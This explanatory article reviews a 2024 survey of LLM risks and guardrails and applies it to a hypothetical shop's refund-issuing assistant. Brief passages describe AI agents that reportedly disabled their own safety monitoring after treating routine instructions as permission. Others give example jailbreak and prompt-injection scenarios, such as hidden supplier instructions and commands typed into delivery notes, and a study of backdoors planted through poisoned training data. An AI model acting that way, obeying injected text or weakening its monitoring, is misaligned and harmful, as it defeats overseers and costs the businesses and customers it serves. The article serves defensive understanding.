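# "Current state of LLM Risks and AI Guardrails" (Ayyamperumal and Ge, 2024): what the survey says and how to use it

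## What the survey is and where it came from

"Current state of LLM Risks and AI Guardrails" is a short survey of the risks of deploying a large language model (LLM) and of the safeguards an organisation can place around or inside the model. Suriya Ganesh Ayyamperumal and Limin Ge of Carnegie Mellon University posted it as a preprint on 16 June 2024. An LLM is a program that has learned from a great deal of text to predict the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. Given "The shop opens at nine in the", it assigns a high probability to "morning". By repeating that step, it can answer questions, write letters or, with access to other software, carry out tasks. It can produce a wrong opening time or an insult just as fluently, so deployers add safeguards, commonly called guardrails.

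Ayyamperumal and Ge write for people who deploy large language models. They aim to explore the risks of deployment and to evaluate current ways of building guardrails and aligning models (getting them to behave as intended). They list nine risks, sort the safeguards into three layers, name five difficulties in building them, and describe three open-source tools. They end with a few lines on limitations and a conclusion.

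The survey reports no experiments, so any claim that one approach is better than another depends on the works it cites. Ayyamperumal and Ge don't explain how they searched for or chose their 46 references, 30 of which are from 2023 or 2024, so readers can't tell what they looked for or left out. They warn that some of the strategies "might get obsolete or proven wrong, very fast".

Most of the survey's risk list concerns bias, reliability and opacity, though the title may suggest a paper about attacks. Jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting forbidden answers out of a model, come up only in passing, in the discussion of data poisoning (planting harmful examples in a model's training data). Prompt injection, in which a model follows instructions hidden in text it reads, gets about a paragraph. The abstract has a similar balance. It lists bias, unsafe actions, dataset poisoning, lack of explainability,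 hallucinations (fluent statements that are false) and non-reproducibility, and only poisoning requires an attacker. No title in the reference list contains the word "jailbreak". One contains "prompt injection", but that paper, by Eunbi Choi and colleagues, is about building a fixed prompt into a model's parameters, not about the attack.

### The basic terms

A furniture shop puts an LLM on its website to answer customers. It starts with a system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before any customer's message, such as "Answer only questions about our furniture and deliveries." It may then add a guardrail, which the survey defines as an algorithm that monitors the model's inputs and outputs and can block or change them. One example is a check that stops any reply containing another customer's address. Ayyamperumal and Ge also include measures that supply the model with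 documents or retrain it, so they cover more than their definition does. The shop might also use a judge model, a second LLM that rates the first one's work, for instance by marking each draft reply as polite or rude before it is sent.

A jailbreak is an input that gets the model to produce what its developer trained or told it to refuse. For example, a customer asks the assistant to play a character who has no rules, then asks the character how to make a weapon. In a prompt injection, the malicious text often comes from a source other than the user. For example, a supplier hides a line in a product page telling any AI that reads it to recommend the supplier's sofas, and the assistant follows that instruction when it was only supposed to look up the dimensions. The possible harm is greater if the assistant is an agent, an LLM that can act through tools. With access to the payment system,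 it could pay an undeserved refund instead of only promising one.

Several safeguards depend on comparing texts by meaning. A program first turns each text into an embedding, a list of numbers chosen so that texts with similar meanings lie close together. It can then compute the cosine similarity of two embeddings, the cosine of the angle between them:

cos θ = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose "I want a refund" becomes (3, 4), "Give me my money back" becomes (4, 3) and "Do you sell lamps?" becomes (4, −3). The first two have a similarity of 24/25, or 0.96, while the first and third have a similarity of 0. A guardrail with a rule about refunds can therefore catch the second sentence even though it shares no important word with the first.

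Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) often uses the same comparison to fetch relevant documents, which it puts in the prompt so that the model answers from them. When asked about returns, the shop's system finds its returns policy and gives it to the model along with the question. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a chosen dataset, such as a thousand of the shop's best past replies. It changes the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output.

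The survey's three layers follow from these distinctions. The gatekeeper layer consists of safeguards around the model: system prompts, input checks and response checks, such as the address filter. The knowledge anchor layer grounds answers in retrieved documents, such as the returns policy. The parametric layer covers changes made through training, as with the thousand replies. The abstract calls these layers external, secondary and internal, which can confuse a reader who goes on to the body of the paper.

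### An unfinished text

That mismatch is one of many signs that the preprint did not get a final edit. Empty "cite[]" markers appear in place of references, and a cross-reference points to "??". A sentence in the privacy passage breaks off. The date "december 2024" appears in the paper, which was posted in June 2024. The preprint gives the base model of Llama Guard, a safety classifier from Meta, as the seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 and, a paragraph later, as the original Llama of the same size.

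This limits what a reader can take on trust, though it doesn't make the survey's advice wrong. A survey is mainly useful for finding other people's evidence, and readers can't use it that way for a claim followed by an empty citation marker.

### An earlier paper on the same ground

In February 2024, four months before the survey, a group led from the University of Liverpool released a position paper that covers much of the same ground, *Building Guardrails for Large Language Models* (Dong, Mu and colleagues, 2024). The International Conference on Machine Learning, one of the field's main venues, published it that summer. In their introduction, Dong, Mu and colleagues start with the rapid spread of LLMs and worries about ethical use, biased data, privacy and robustness. They then discuss the safety measures that developers have built, and argue that the models' complexity and the closed nature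 of products such as ChatGPT make it hard to work on a model from the inside. This leads them to guardrails, which act on a finished model from outside. They define a guardrail as an algorithm that takes in a prompt, a reply or both, and determines whether and how to act on the risks in them. The survey's introduction closely resembles theirs in order and argument.

Its passage on safeguards added through training does the same. Dong and colleagues first describe adding adversarial examples, inputs designed to make the model fail, to the training data. They then cover safety measures within reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's ratings of answers to steer the model, followed by changes to the loss function, the measure of error that training tries to reduce. They finish with the drawbacks: the model may lose old abilities as it acquires new ones, retraining is expensive,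 and outsiders cannot retrain a closed model.

Both papers also review the same three tools: Llama Guard, NeMo Guardrails and Guardrails AI. Here the wording can be set side by side:

| Tool | Dong and colleagues | Ayyamperumal and Ge |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | "developed by Meta on the Llama2-7b architecture" | "created by Meta based on llama2-7b model" |
| NeMo Guardrails | LLMs are "extensively used throughout the guardrail process" | "heavily utilizes LLMs" |
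| Guardrails AI | "a specific XML format" | "a customized XML format" |

These pairs are weaker evidence of closeness than the shared order of argument, since any two accounts of the same software will have facts in common. Ayyamperumal and Ge also add a complaint that the earlier review lacks, that NeMo Guardrails has no control on the cost of a request. Their reference list does not include the earlier paper, although at least eight of the 46 works on the list also appear in that paper, among them three rather specialised studies of bias. The texts alone cannot show how the resemblance came about. The earlier paper is also worth consulting for anyone who wants to cite the case for guardrails, because its argument is fuller and its references are in place.

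It also has a thesis, which the survey lacks. Dong and colleagues argue that the hard part of building a guardrail is often deciding what it should do. Many filters treat words such as "guns" and "crime" as warning signs, but a model that helps with crime prevention needs those words. Privacy rules differ between countries, and between a company's internal and public tools. Dong and colleagues see no valid justification for the popular method of blocking anything above a fixed toxicity score. They want a multidisciplinary team to work out and justify the requirements for each setting, treating the social and technical sides as one system.

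They then want developers to build the guardrail the way engineers build safety-critical software, and they cite ISO 26262, a standard for road vehicles, and DO-178, one for aircraft. The process runs from specification through design, implementation and testing to release. One version, the V-model, pairs each stage of development with its own tests, so developers find untestable requirements early.

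Requirements can also conflict. As an example, the paper cites Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou, who found that ChatGPT's replies to sensitive questions shrank from over 600 characters to about 140 between March and June 2023. Shorter refusals may be safer, but they tell the user less. Dong and colleagues report an objection from Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor that a change in a model's behaviour does not mean it has lost an ability. When requirements conflict, the paper proposes finding the Pareto front, the set of designs in which no requirement can improve without another getting worse, and choosing from that set.

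Ayyamperumal and Ge see the same tensions, including accuracy against privacy and flexibility against stability. They conclude that good design needs a deep understanding of the intended use, the regulations and the ethics, but they do not propose who should settle these questions or by what procedure. The Liverpool proposal is more definite, but it relies largely on arguments from other branches of engineering and does not include a test of whether a guardrail built this way works better.

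Much the same group later expanded the work into a full literature review, *Safeguarding large language models* (Dong, Mu and colleagues, 2025), which *Artificial Intelligence Review* published in October 2025. The review keeps the definition and much of the introduction, doubles the number of tools to six and adds a long treatment of attacks and defences. It compares the six tools against eight desirable properties and credits none of them with robustness. It is a better starting point than the 2024 survey for readers interested in jailbreaks.

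### How later papers use the survey

Two papers from January 2026 cite the survey, but neither relies on it heavily. Broadhurst, Safi and colleagues (2026), in *Lattice*, cite it once, in their introduction, alongside two other works, to support the general point that conversational systems need some way to prevent harmful outputs. Unlike the survey, their paper, written at the company Distyl AI, presents a new system, which writes and revises its own guardrails, and measures it against two of the three tools that Ayyamperumal and Ge describe.

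The other citation is in *Introducing the Generative Application Firewall (GAF)* (Vendrell Farreny, Jordà Roca and colleagues, 2026), in which the security company NeuralTrust proposes a single protective layer for LLM applications, modelled on the firewalls that guard websites. Its glossary defines guardrails as "Constraints that define model allowances", which developers implement through templates, filters or validation, and cites the survey as the source. The survey doesn't use that wording, and it means something different by the term. A constraint is a rule about what the model may do, whereas the survey's guardrail is the algorithm that monitors the traffic and intervenes. The glossary also has a separate entry, "prompt guard", for a model that inspects prompts before they reach the LLM, which the survey's definition of a guardrail already covers. Anyone comparing products or papers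 should therefore check what each one means by "guardrail". The NeuralTrust reference list still gives the survey as a 2024 preprint, with no journal or conference.

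## Listing the risks of a deployment

Suppose the furniture shop now lets its website assistant read customers' order records and the shop's help pages, and issue refunds. The shop pays for access to a provider's model through an API, a connection over which the shop's software sends text and gets text back.

Ayyamperumal and Ge group the risks of such a deployment under nine headings: bias, fairness, agentic systems, safety and reliability, poisoned datasets, explainability, hallucinations, non-reproducibility, and privacy and copyright. The headings include faults (hallucinations), types of product (agentic systems) and goals (fairness). To use the list, the shop has to turn each heading into a specific event that could affect its own customers or money.

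### Bias and fairness

For the shop, bias would mean that customers with equally good claims get different treatment because of who they seem to be. Ayyamperumal and Ge trace bias mainly to prejudice in the training text. They divide tests for it into intrinsic tests, which measure it in the model's embeddings, and extrinsic tests, which measure it in what the model does on a task.

The survey's main intrinsic test is the Word Embedding Association Test, but its references for the test are poor. It cites a 2021 psychology paper on moral bias that merely applied the test, and it cites a 2008 psychology paper for the sentence version, although neither version existed then. *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases* (Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan, 2016) introduced the test and found that embeddings learned from web text reproduce associations that psychologists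 had measured in people, including harmless ones about flowers and insects and harmful ones about race and gender. *On Measuring Social Biases in Sentence Encoders* (May, Wang and colleagues, 2019) extended the test to sentences.

The test takes two groups of target words, X and Y, and two sets of attribute words, A and B. X and Y might be first names common among white and Black Americans, with pleasant words such as "love" in A and unpleasant ones such as "rotten" in B. Each target word w gets a score, its mean cosine similarity to the words in A minus its mean cosine similarity to those in B:

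s(w) = mean cos(w, a) − mean cos(w, b)

The effect size d is the difference between the two groups' mean scores, divided by the standard deviation of the scores of all the target words:

d = (mean s in X − mean s in Y) / (standard deviation of s over X and Y together)

Suppose the two names in X score 0.30 and 0.20, and the two in Y score 0.05 and −0.05. The means are 0.25 and 0. The sample standard deviation of the four scores is about 0.155, so d is about 1.6.

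That is a high value, since d cannot exceed 2 when the groups are of equal size, but it is still weak evidence. Four names can be split into two pairs in only six ways, so chance alone would produce the most lopsided split one time in six. The effect size also measures how cleanly the groups separate, not how far apart they are. If every score were a tenth as large, d would still be 1.6.

To test sentences, May and colleagues put the same words into bland templates such as "This is Katie." and tested seven models. Some results made little sense. In BERT, a leading model of the time, the test found a highly significant link between gender and the math-versus-art contrast, but no significant link when science replaced math. They warn that the test can detect bias but cannot show that a model is free of it.

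The shop usually can't run these tests on its assistant. Ayyamperumal and Ge mention in their discussion of safeguards that API customers don't see a model's architecture or token probabilities, but they don't connect this with the bias tests. Some providers sell embeddings, generally from a separate model. If the shop tested those, it would learn something about its document search but little about the assistant's replies.

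The shop may not lose much. In *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020) trained hundreds of models on embeddings whose bias they had raised or lowered. They found no reliable correlation between the embeddings' bias scores and the models' bias in two tasks, working out whom a pronoun refers to and detecting hate speech. A re-analysis, *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings* (2024), took the test's words from the tasks. The scores then correlated moderately to highly with bias in the pronoun task, but hardly at all in hate-speech detection. Both studies used an older technique that gives each word one fixed embedding.

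Evidence from newer models is mixed. *Bias after Prompting* (Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues, 2025) measured how much more often a model picks a given occupation when a sentence contains "he" rather than "she". It took this measure from both the model's next-token probabilities and its answers to prompts, and the two correlated at 0.94 or more in all four models. But the intrinsic measure, the one based on probabilities, is already a choice between answers on the same sentences, so the result isn't evidence for tests on embeddings. *Let's Unlearn Stereotypes Before Decision-Making* (Arzaghi, Dehghanpour Farashah and colleagues, 2025) went beyond correlation by retraining three open models to even out stereotyped answers to questions such as who often has trouble repaying a loan. Classifiers built on the retrained models made fairer decisions in most settings, on data about credit, employment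 and income.

*Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (Abdullah X, 2026) reports the opposite result. Eight recent models guessed the schooling of people with various Chilean surnames, then scored applicants who differed only in surname. Gemini 3.6 Flash put the probability of high status 62 percentage points higher for elite surnames than for common ones, yet it scored the applicants almost identically. Across the eight models, the correlation between the association score and the difference in decisions was 0.20 (p = 0.63). The sample is small, and hardly any of the models showed a difference in decisions, so there was little for the association score to predict.

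On this evidence, a bias score is most useful when its task resembles the real one, which for the shop is deciding refunds. Ayyamperumal and Ge list a suitable method, counterfactual evaluation, alongside two public datasets on pronouns and stereotypes that have little to do with refunds. The shop could take 200 past requests, copy each with only the customer's name changed, and have the assistant decide both versions. Suppose the decision changes in 16 of the 200 pairs, a flip rate of 8%. If eight flips favour each group of names, the decisions are inconsistent but favour neither group overall. If 14 favour one group, that group's refund rate is six percentage points higher, and chance would produce a split at least that uneven only about 0.4% of the time. The shop should also submit the unchanged requests twice, because some decisions will flip even when the name stays the same.

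Mayilvaghanan, Gupta and Kumar (2026), in *Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of LLM-Based Contact Center Agent Quality Assurance System*, computed this flip rate for 18 models that graded human call-centre staff from 3,000 real transcripts. Changing details that should not matter, such as the employee's name or past scores, reversed between 5.4% and 13.0% of yes-or-no verdicts, depending on the model. Instructions to be fair helped only modestly. Christian and Mazor (2026), in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, found that telling a model to ignore gender or race fails to offset the bias and sometimes backfires. Consulting a copy of the model that had not seen this information led to fairer decisions. The shop can apply a simpler version of that remedy by keeping customers' names out of the refund decision.

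Removing names won't help if the bias comes in through the way people write. In *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms*, Harvey, Kizilcec and Koenecke (2025) put 720 versions of typical shoppers' questions to Rufus, Amazon's shopping chatbot. When a product question included the verb "is", as in "Is this jacket machine washable?", Rufus answered incorrectly 6% of the time (6 of 108). Without the verb, as is common in African American and Singaporean English, it failed 69% of the time (25 of 36). A program rewrote the questions by grammatical rules, so these are not failure rates for real speakers of either dialect. Still, this is the evidence closest to the shop's own case, and the test only required typing questions into the chatbot.

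The survey gives fairness its own heading but only one short paragraph, which calls for impartial treatment and equitable outcomes without giving a way to measure either. Impartial treatment can still lead to inequitable outcomes. If the assistant requires a photograph of the damage from everyone, it treats all customers alike and passes the name test, but some blind customers may lose refunds that the shop owes them. Equality of opportunity, one of the measures that Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues use, would show this because it compares the share of deserving cases approved in each group. If the assistant pays 90 of 100 valid claims from one group and 80 of 100 from another, the gap is ten points. To calculate the gap, the shop must know which claims were valid and which group each customer belongs to, and it may not have that data.

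### Agentic systems, safety and reliability

The refund tool makes the assistant an agent, and its mistakes can cost money immediately. Ayyamperumal and Ge describe agents under one heading and their requirements under the next, safety and reliability. They say agents need tests in unusual situations, fail-safes and current information about their surroundings. A good test case would be a refund request for a lamp that the customer bought partly with a gift card and sent back in two parcels. A fail-safe might let staff take over a conversation or switch refunds off.

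The need for current information is easy to overlook. The model keeps no memory from one call to the next, so the assistant has only what the shop's software puts into the prompt. If a member of staff refunded the customer by telephone ten minutes ago and the order record does not show it yet, the assistant may issue a second refund, and the shop would lose the money even though the model worked correctly.

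By mid-October 2026, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its own agents misbehaving, as Fortune reported that month in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*. Days later, ABC News described two cases in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (October 2026) in which agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. The disclosures don't include a total number of tasks, so nobody can calculate a failure rate from them. The shop's assistant also has far less freedom than a developer's research agents. But the two monitoring cases began with ordinary instructions, so the shop can't assume that only a malicious customer will cause its assistant to overstep.

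### Poisoned datasets and explainability

Poisoned training data could reach the shop's assistant through the text the provider trained the model on, or through examples the shop uses for fine-tuning. Researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute studied the first route in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (October 2025). About 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a backdoor, a hidden response to a trigger phrase, in models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters. The largest model needed no more poisoned documents than the smallest, even though it had trained on over 20 times as much text. The backdoor only made the models produce gibberish, so the study doesn't show how many documents a more damaging attack would need.

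The shop has more control over the fine-tuning route. In *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect*, Clarke and colleagues (November 2026) found that, in small models, poisoned examples with little effect alone can create a hidden backdoor when mixed with clean, contrasting examples. So if the shop tested a purchased batch of support transcripts by itself before mixing it with its own, the test might miss the problem.

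Explainability matters in practice when a customer asks why the assistant turned down a claim. The assistant will readily write a reason, but that reason may not describe the process that led to the refusal. Ayyamperumal and Ge call the models black boxes, which is still largely accurate. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Jack Lindsey of Anthropic announced that the company's interpretability team was moving away from trying to explain neural networks completely, which had proved difficult, and towards safety work that could produce results within 18 months. The team can increasingly translate a model's internal activity into text, and Anthropic runs monitors based on such tools, but the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be a main safeguard.

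A shop that uses the model through an API can't look inside it, but it can save the order record, the policy text and the decision for each refund. If a customer suspects that their surname affected the decision, staff can rerun the saved request several times without the surname and see whether the outcome changes. This won't fully explain the decision, but it may answer the question the complaint depends on.

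### Hallucinations and non-reproducibility

Ayyamperumal and Ge say that models hallucinate because they learn patterns without being able to tell truth from fiction. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) give a more exact account in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. They asked an open model for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. The model gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

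Kalai and colleagues attribute part of the problem to pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns from a large body of text. A person's name doesn't predict their birthday, so a model can't work out a date it hasn't properly learned, but it is still trained to produce text that looks like the text it has seen. They show mathematically that producing valid statements is at least as hard as telling valid statements from invalid ones, and derive a minimum error rate from this. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear there exactly once, a model fresh from pretraining should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. Hallucination isn't inevitable, since a model that always replied "I don't know" would never hallucinate, but that model wouldn't be useful.

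The other part is that most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an "I don't know". A model with a 10% chance of being right then averages 0.1 points by guessing and none by saying "I don't know", so developers who train for high scores end up with models that guess. If benchmarks deducted three points for each wrong answer, guessing would raise the average score only when the model was more than 75% confident, because at 75% the expected score is 0.75 × 1 − 0.25 × 3 = 0, the same as for "I don't know".

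The shop's returns policy is an arbitrary fact, like a person's birthday. No pattern determines whether customers have 28 days or 30 to return an item, and the policy may have appeared in the model's training data only once or not at all. The assistant therefore needs the policy in its prompt, and retrieval can put it there.

Even with the right policy, the assistant may approve a claim in the morning and refuse the same claim in the afternoon. Ayyamperumal and Ge attribute such variation to random elements in training and in the model's calculations. Randomness in training can't explain the two answers, since both come from the same finished model. Part of the variation is deliberate, because the software normally picks each token at random from the likely ones. A setting called temperature controls how random this choice is, and at zero the software always takes the most probable token.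 But *Pseudowords as probes* (2026), a study of how models handle invented words, reports that models accessed through an API vary somewhat between runs even at temperature zero.

In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025), Horace He and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab explained why a model can answer the same request differently even at temperature zero. Computers round the result of each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. A server processes many users' requests together, and the size of the batch affects the order. When two tokens are almost tied, the tiny difference can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the answer then differs too. In one test, 1,000 identical requests at temperature zero produced 80 different answers. After He and colleagues rewrote the calculations so that batch size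 had no effect, all 1,000 answers matched.

The shop can't rewrite its provider's software, and identical answers to identical requests wouldn't be enough anyway, because customers phrase the same question in many ways. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 544 simple prompts, in groups of four close variants. The best five models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try, but their average fell to 85.8% when they had to be right on every variant and every repeat. These figures don't transfer directly to refund requests, because images accounted for most of the errors and the researchers had picked questions that people would be surprised to see a good model fail. Still, the gap suggests that a shop that tries each test question once will probably overestimate how consistent its assistant is.

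Dishonest customers can also exploit inconsistency. If the assistant wrongly approves a bad claim 5% of the time, and a customer can start a fresh conversation after each refusal, ten attempts give about a 40% chance of at least one approval.

### Privacy and copyright

The last heading covers text that a model memorised in training and may reproduce, including private data and copyrighted work. For this assistant, order records are the greater concern. They contain names, addresses and purchases, and enter the prompt whenever the assistant looks up an order. If the software fetches the wrong record, or a customer persuades the assistant to check a neighbour's delivery, the assistant can reveal private data that the model never memorised. Copyright is a smaller concern in short replies about sofas, though the risk would grow if the shop also used the model to write its catalogue.

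### What the list leaves out

The survey's nine headings don't include deliberate misuse, so they leave out the customer who keeps retrying and the one who asks about a neighbour. They don't include jailbreaks or prompt injection either, although a refund tool gives people a reason to attempt both. A customer might claim to be the store manager running a test and tell the assistant to approve the next request. Another might type an instruction into the delivery notes when placing an order, so that the assistant later reads it as part of the order record.

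The survey also doesn't rank the risks by likelihood or harm, so a shop with a week to prepare can't tell from it where to start. This is one possible ranking for the refund assistant:

| Rank | What could happen | Why it ranks here | Survey heading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A customer, or a hidden instruction, gets the assistant to pay a refund that is not due | People profit from it and can repeat it | None |
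| 2 | The assistant reveals another customer's order | Probably rarer, but the shop cannot take it back | Privacy, in part |
| 3 | The assistant misstates the returns policy or pays twice | Probably the most frequent, but usually cheap to correct | Hallucinations; safety and reliability |
| 4 | Customers get worse service because of their name or dialect | Serious, and no single conversation reveals it | Bias; fairness |
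| 5 | The same claim gets different answers | Mostly an annoyance, but it helps people who retry | Non-reproducibility |
| 6 | Poisoned training data plants a hidden behaviour | Unlikely to target one shop | Poisoned datasets |

Explainability has no row because it is mainly a reason the other risks are hard to diagnose, not an event in itself. The ranking is a judgment that depends partly on what the assistant can do, and the shop should revise it as it collects more records of complaints and mistaken refunds. Without the refund tool, the first risk would only be a promise that staff could decline to honour, and revealing another customer's order would rank first.

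## Placing safeguards at three layers

A customer writes to the shop's assistant: "The lamp in order 4417 arrived cracked. Can I have my money back?" The shop can add safeguards at the survey's three layers: around the model (gatekeeper), in the documents it reads (knowledge anchor) and in its parameters (parametric).

### The gatekeeper layer

An input classifier, usually a smaller model than the assistant's, reads the message first and estimates how likely it is to be harmful. If the score exceeds the shop's limit, the software refuses the message or passes it to staff. Ayyamperumal and Ge place this check at the tokenization stage, but tokenization only splits text into tokens and doesn't distinguish complaints from attacks.

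Another model may then rewrite the message. If the customer pasted in three old emails and an angry paragraph, the rewritten version might be "Customer reports a cracked lamp in order 4417 and asks for a refund." Rewriting removes text that could mislead the assistant, but it can also remove important details, such as that the customer paid partly with a gift card.

The software then adds the system prompt, which contains the shop's rules, and sends everything to the model. The model receives the rules and the customer's words as one stream of tokens, so the rules make good behaviour more likely but can't guarantee it. After the model drafts a reply, a response check can look for problems such as another customer's address.

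Lee, Banerjee and Lee (2026), in *Accessed, never disclosed*, measured how well system prompts restrain an agent. They gave five models clinical tasks on synthetic patient records, along with a tool that returned names, addresses and other identifiers that many of the tasks didn't require. When the system prompt encouraged the agent to gather everything, three of the models used the tool unnecessarily in 13.8% to 96.9% of trials. Under the strictest policy they still did so in 1.3% to 6.7%, while the other two models never did. Restrictions also led one of those two, Claude Opus 4.8, to skip necessary look-ups, 15.4% of them under a milder policy.

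In the same experiment, a response check that reads only answers would have missed 48% to 93% of the unnecessary look-ups those three models made under the strictest policy, because those look-ups left no identifier in the answer.

Ayyamperumal and Ge concede that people can sometimes bypass even sophisticated protections, and determined attackers have got past published defences. An input filter can block some attacks before they reach the assistant, but the shop shouldn't rely on it to stop them all.

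### The knowledge anchor layer

Before any customer writes, the shop splits its help pages into passages and stores an embedding of each. When the message about the lamp arrives, the software embeds it, compares it with the stored passages and puts the closest ones in the prompt.

Suppose the rule on damaged goods has a cosine similarity of 0.84 to the message, the rule that customers must send a photograph has 0.76, and the page on delivery times has 0.52. With a threshold of 0.7, the assistant retrieves the first two. With a threshold of 0.8, it misses the photograph rule and may approve a refund without asking for a photograph. The survey recommends close matches for reliability and for protection from adversaries, but similarity shows only that two texts are about the same thing, so last year's returns policy would score about as well as this year's.

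Real systems often do more than this. Vollmer, Schorn and colleagues (2026), in *A Self-Controlled Benchmark of Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Large Language Models*, split a 156-page German guideline on oral cancer into passages of about 400 tokens. Each passage overlapped the next by 64 tokens, so a cut was less likely to separate a rule from its exception. For each question, their software combined a cosine search with a keyword search, re-scored the top 20 passages with another model and gave the best five to the model that answered.

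### Does retrieval reduce hallucination?

Vollmer and colleagues put 50 questions to five models, with and without this retrieval. The share of answers containing a hallucination, as scored by an automated judge, fell from 42% to 4% with retrieval. The team had tried to hide from its expert reviewers which answers used retrieval, but the experts guessed correctly 98.5% of the time, so the team didn't rely on their ratings to measure the effect.

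A second paired comparison found an effect in the same direction. In *Locally Deployed Large Language Models for AI-Assisted Outpatient Prescription Review*, a model reviewed 213 prescriptions twice, once with text from the drugs' package inserts and once without. Adding the text reduced the share of reviews with a hallucination from 19.7% to 4.7%. Eight of the ten remaining errors concerned drug interactions, mostly in patients taking several drugs.

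The choice of source makes a large difference. *Reducing Hallucinations and Trade-Offs in Responses in Generative AI Chatbots* reports hallucinations in 2% of answers about cancer when the chatbot drew on a curated information service, 18% when it drew on Google results and 39% when it had no retrieval. This suggests that the shop's own current help pages would be a better source than a general web search.

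Retrieval helps less when the questions are hard. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) tested models on specialised questions in law, medicine, research and coding, with follow-up questions. The best configuration, Claude Opus 4.5 with web search, hallucinated in about 30% of cases, compared with about 60% without search. Newer models may do better. A common failure, citing a real document for something it doesn't contain, would be easy to miss in a support chat.

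Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli (2026), in *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?*, examined eight legal systems that all used retrieval. The best one hallucinated in 8% of answers on one body of law and 20% on another, and the worst in nearly half. None was tested without retrieval, so these figures don't show how many errors retrieval prevented. Questions with a false premise caused particular trouble, so the shop should test messages such as "Since you allow 60 days for returns, can I send this back?" when the real limit is 30 days.

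Sometimes the search fails to find the right passage. In *Multi-step retrieval and reasoning improves radiology question answering with large language models*, a radiologist applying a strict standard judged the retrieved material relevant for only 48 of 104 questions. Retrieval raised average accuracy from 67% to 75% overall, and from 68% to 81% on those 48. *MuninAI* (2026) reports that simple retrieval did worse than no retrieval on all three models tested. Two of the models tended to decline to answer when the search missed the relevant document, even though they might have known the answer. Declining lowers a benchmark score, but a shop should want its support assistant to decline and call a member of staff in that situation.

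The instructions that accompany the retrieved documents also seem to matter. In *Self-evolving Agentic Customer Support System at LinkedIn*, Wang, Tu and colleagues (2026) report that 5.3% of answers contained unsupported claims with plain retrieval, but less than 0.1% did when they also constrained the assistant to prefer retrieved text to its own knowledge. The test covered only 100 support interactions, and in a separate check the automated evaluation agreed with human labels 87% of the time, so the 0.1% figure is more precise than the evidence allows.

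Overall, the survey's claim about hallucination holds up well, provided that the search finds the right document and the document is current.

### Retrieval and private data

Ayyamperumal and Ge also claim that retrieval makes a model less likely to leak its training data, because the model relies less on what it has memorised. Khaderi, Makhlouf and Zhioua (2026), in *Beyond Single-Turn Privacy*, describe a 2024 experiment by Shenglai Zeng and colleagues that supports this. One test extracted 245 private email addresses from a model without retrieval and 2 with it. The test used single questions, so the result may not hold for conversations with customers.

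Khaderi and colleagues ran ten-turn conversations with three older models whose training data included real company emails. The documents available for retrieval contained none of the contact details the researchers were looking for. Retrieval cut disclosure by 74% to 83% when the software cleared the conversation history before each turn, but by only 26% to 38% when it kept the full history. Keeping even one earlier turn brought disclosure back to about the full-history level, and a support assistant needs to keep at least what the customer has just written.

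They also replaced the retrieved passages with random ones of the same length. The random text produced 91% to 99.5% of the reduction when the history was cleared, and 47% to 78% when it was kept. Much of the benefit therefore came from having more text in the prompt, whereas the survey assumes it comes from grounding the model in relevant documents.

In *Is Memorization Context-Sensitive?*, Satvaty, Sharafi and colleagues (2026) found that adding a document lowered the total number of training passages that three models were likely to reproduce. But many strongly memorised passages stayed extractable whatever the document, and a few became extractable only when one was added. Retrieval therefore gives only weak assurance that a model won't reproduce its training data.

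Retrieval also creates a new way for information to leak. *Differentially Private Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) describes earlier research in which answers revealed sensitive material from the document collection although nobody had explicitly asked for it. If the shop indexes its internal fraud rules alongside its returns policy, a question about refunds may retrieve both. It is safer to index only pages that any customer may read, and to fetch order records separately, using the logged-in customer's identity.

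Retrieved text can cause errors even in the gatekeeper layer. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) tested five guardrail models by adding harmless Wikipedia passages to the text they were checking. This changed 10.9% of their judgments on harmful queries and 8.4% of those on the replies. On the harmful queries, 72% of the changes were from right to wrong. On safe queries, most of the changes corrected false alarms, which suggests that harmless text makes these models more likely to judge content safe. The shop can avoid part of the problem by checking the customer's message before it adds any documents, and checking the documents separately.

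### The parametric layer

Suppose the shop fine-tunes a model on a thousand of its best replies. The training program gives the model a customer's question, measures the probability the model assigns to the good reply, and adjusts the parameters slightly to raise it. After many steps, the model may ask for a photograph without a reminder. But if the returns period changes from 30 days to 28, the shop has to retrain the model, whereas with retrieval it only has to replace a page. Wang and colleagues avoid fine-tuning at LinkedIn for this reason.

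Fine-tuning does not appear to reduce hallucination more than retrieval does. *Fine-Tuning, Retrieval-Augmented Generation, and Hybrid Large Language Models for Postoperative Decision Support* compares them directly. The unmodified model had a mean hallucination score of 2.3, compared with 1.3 after fine-tuning, 1.4 with retrieval and 1.2 with both. The last three scores did not differ significantly.

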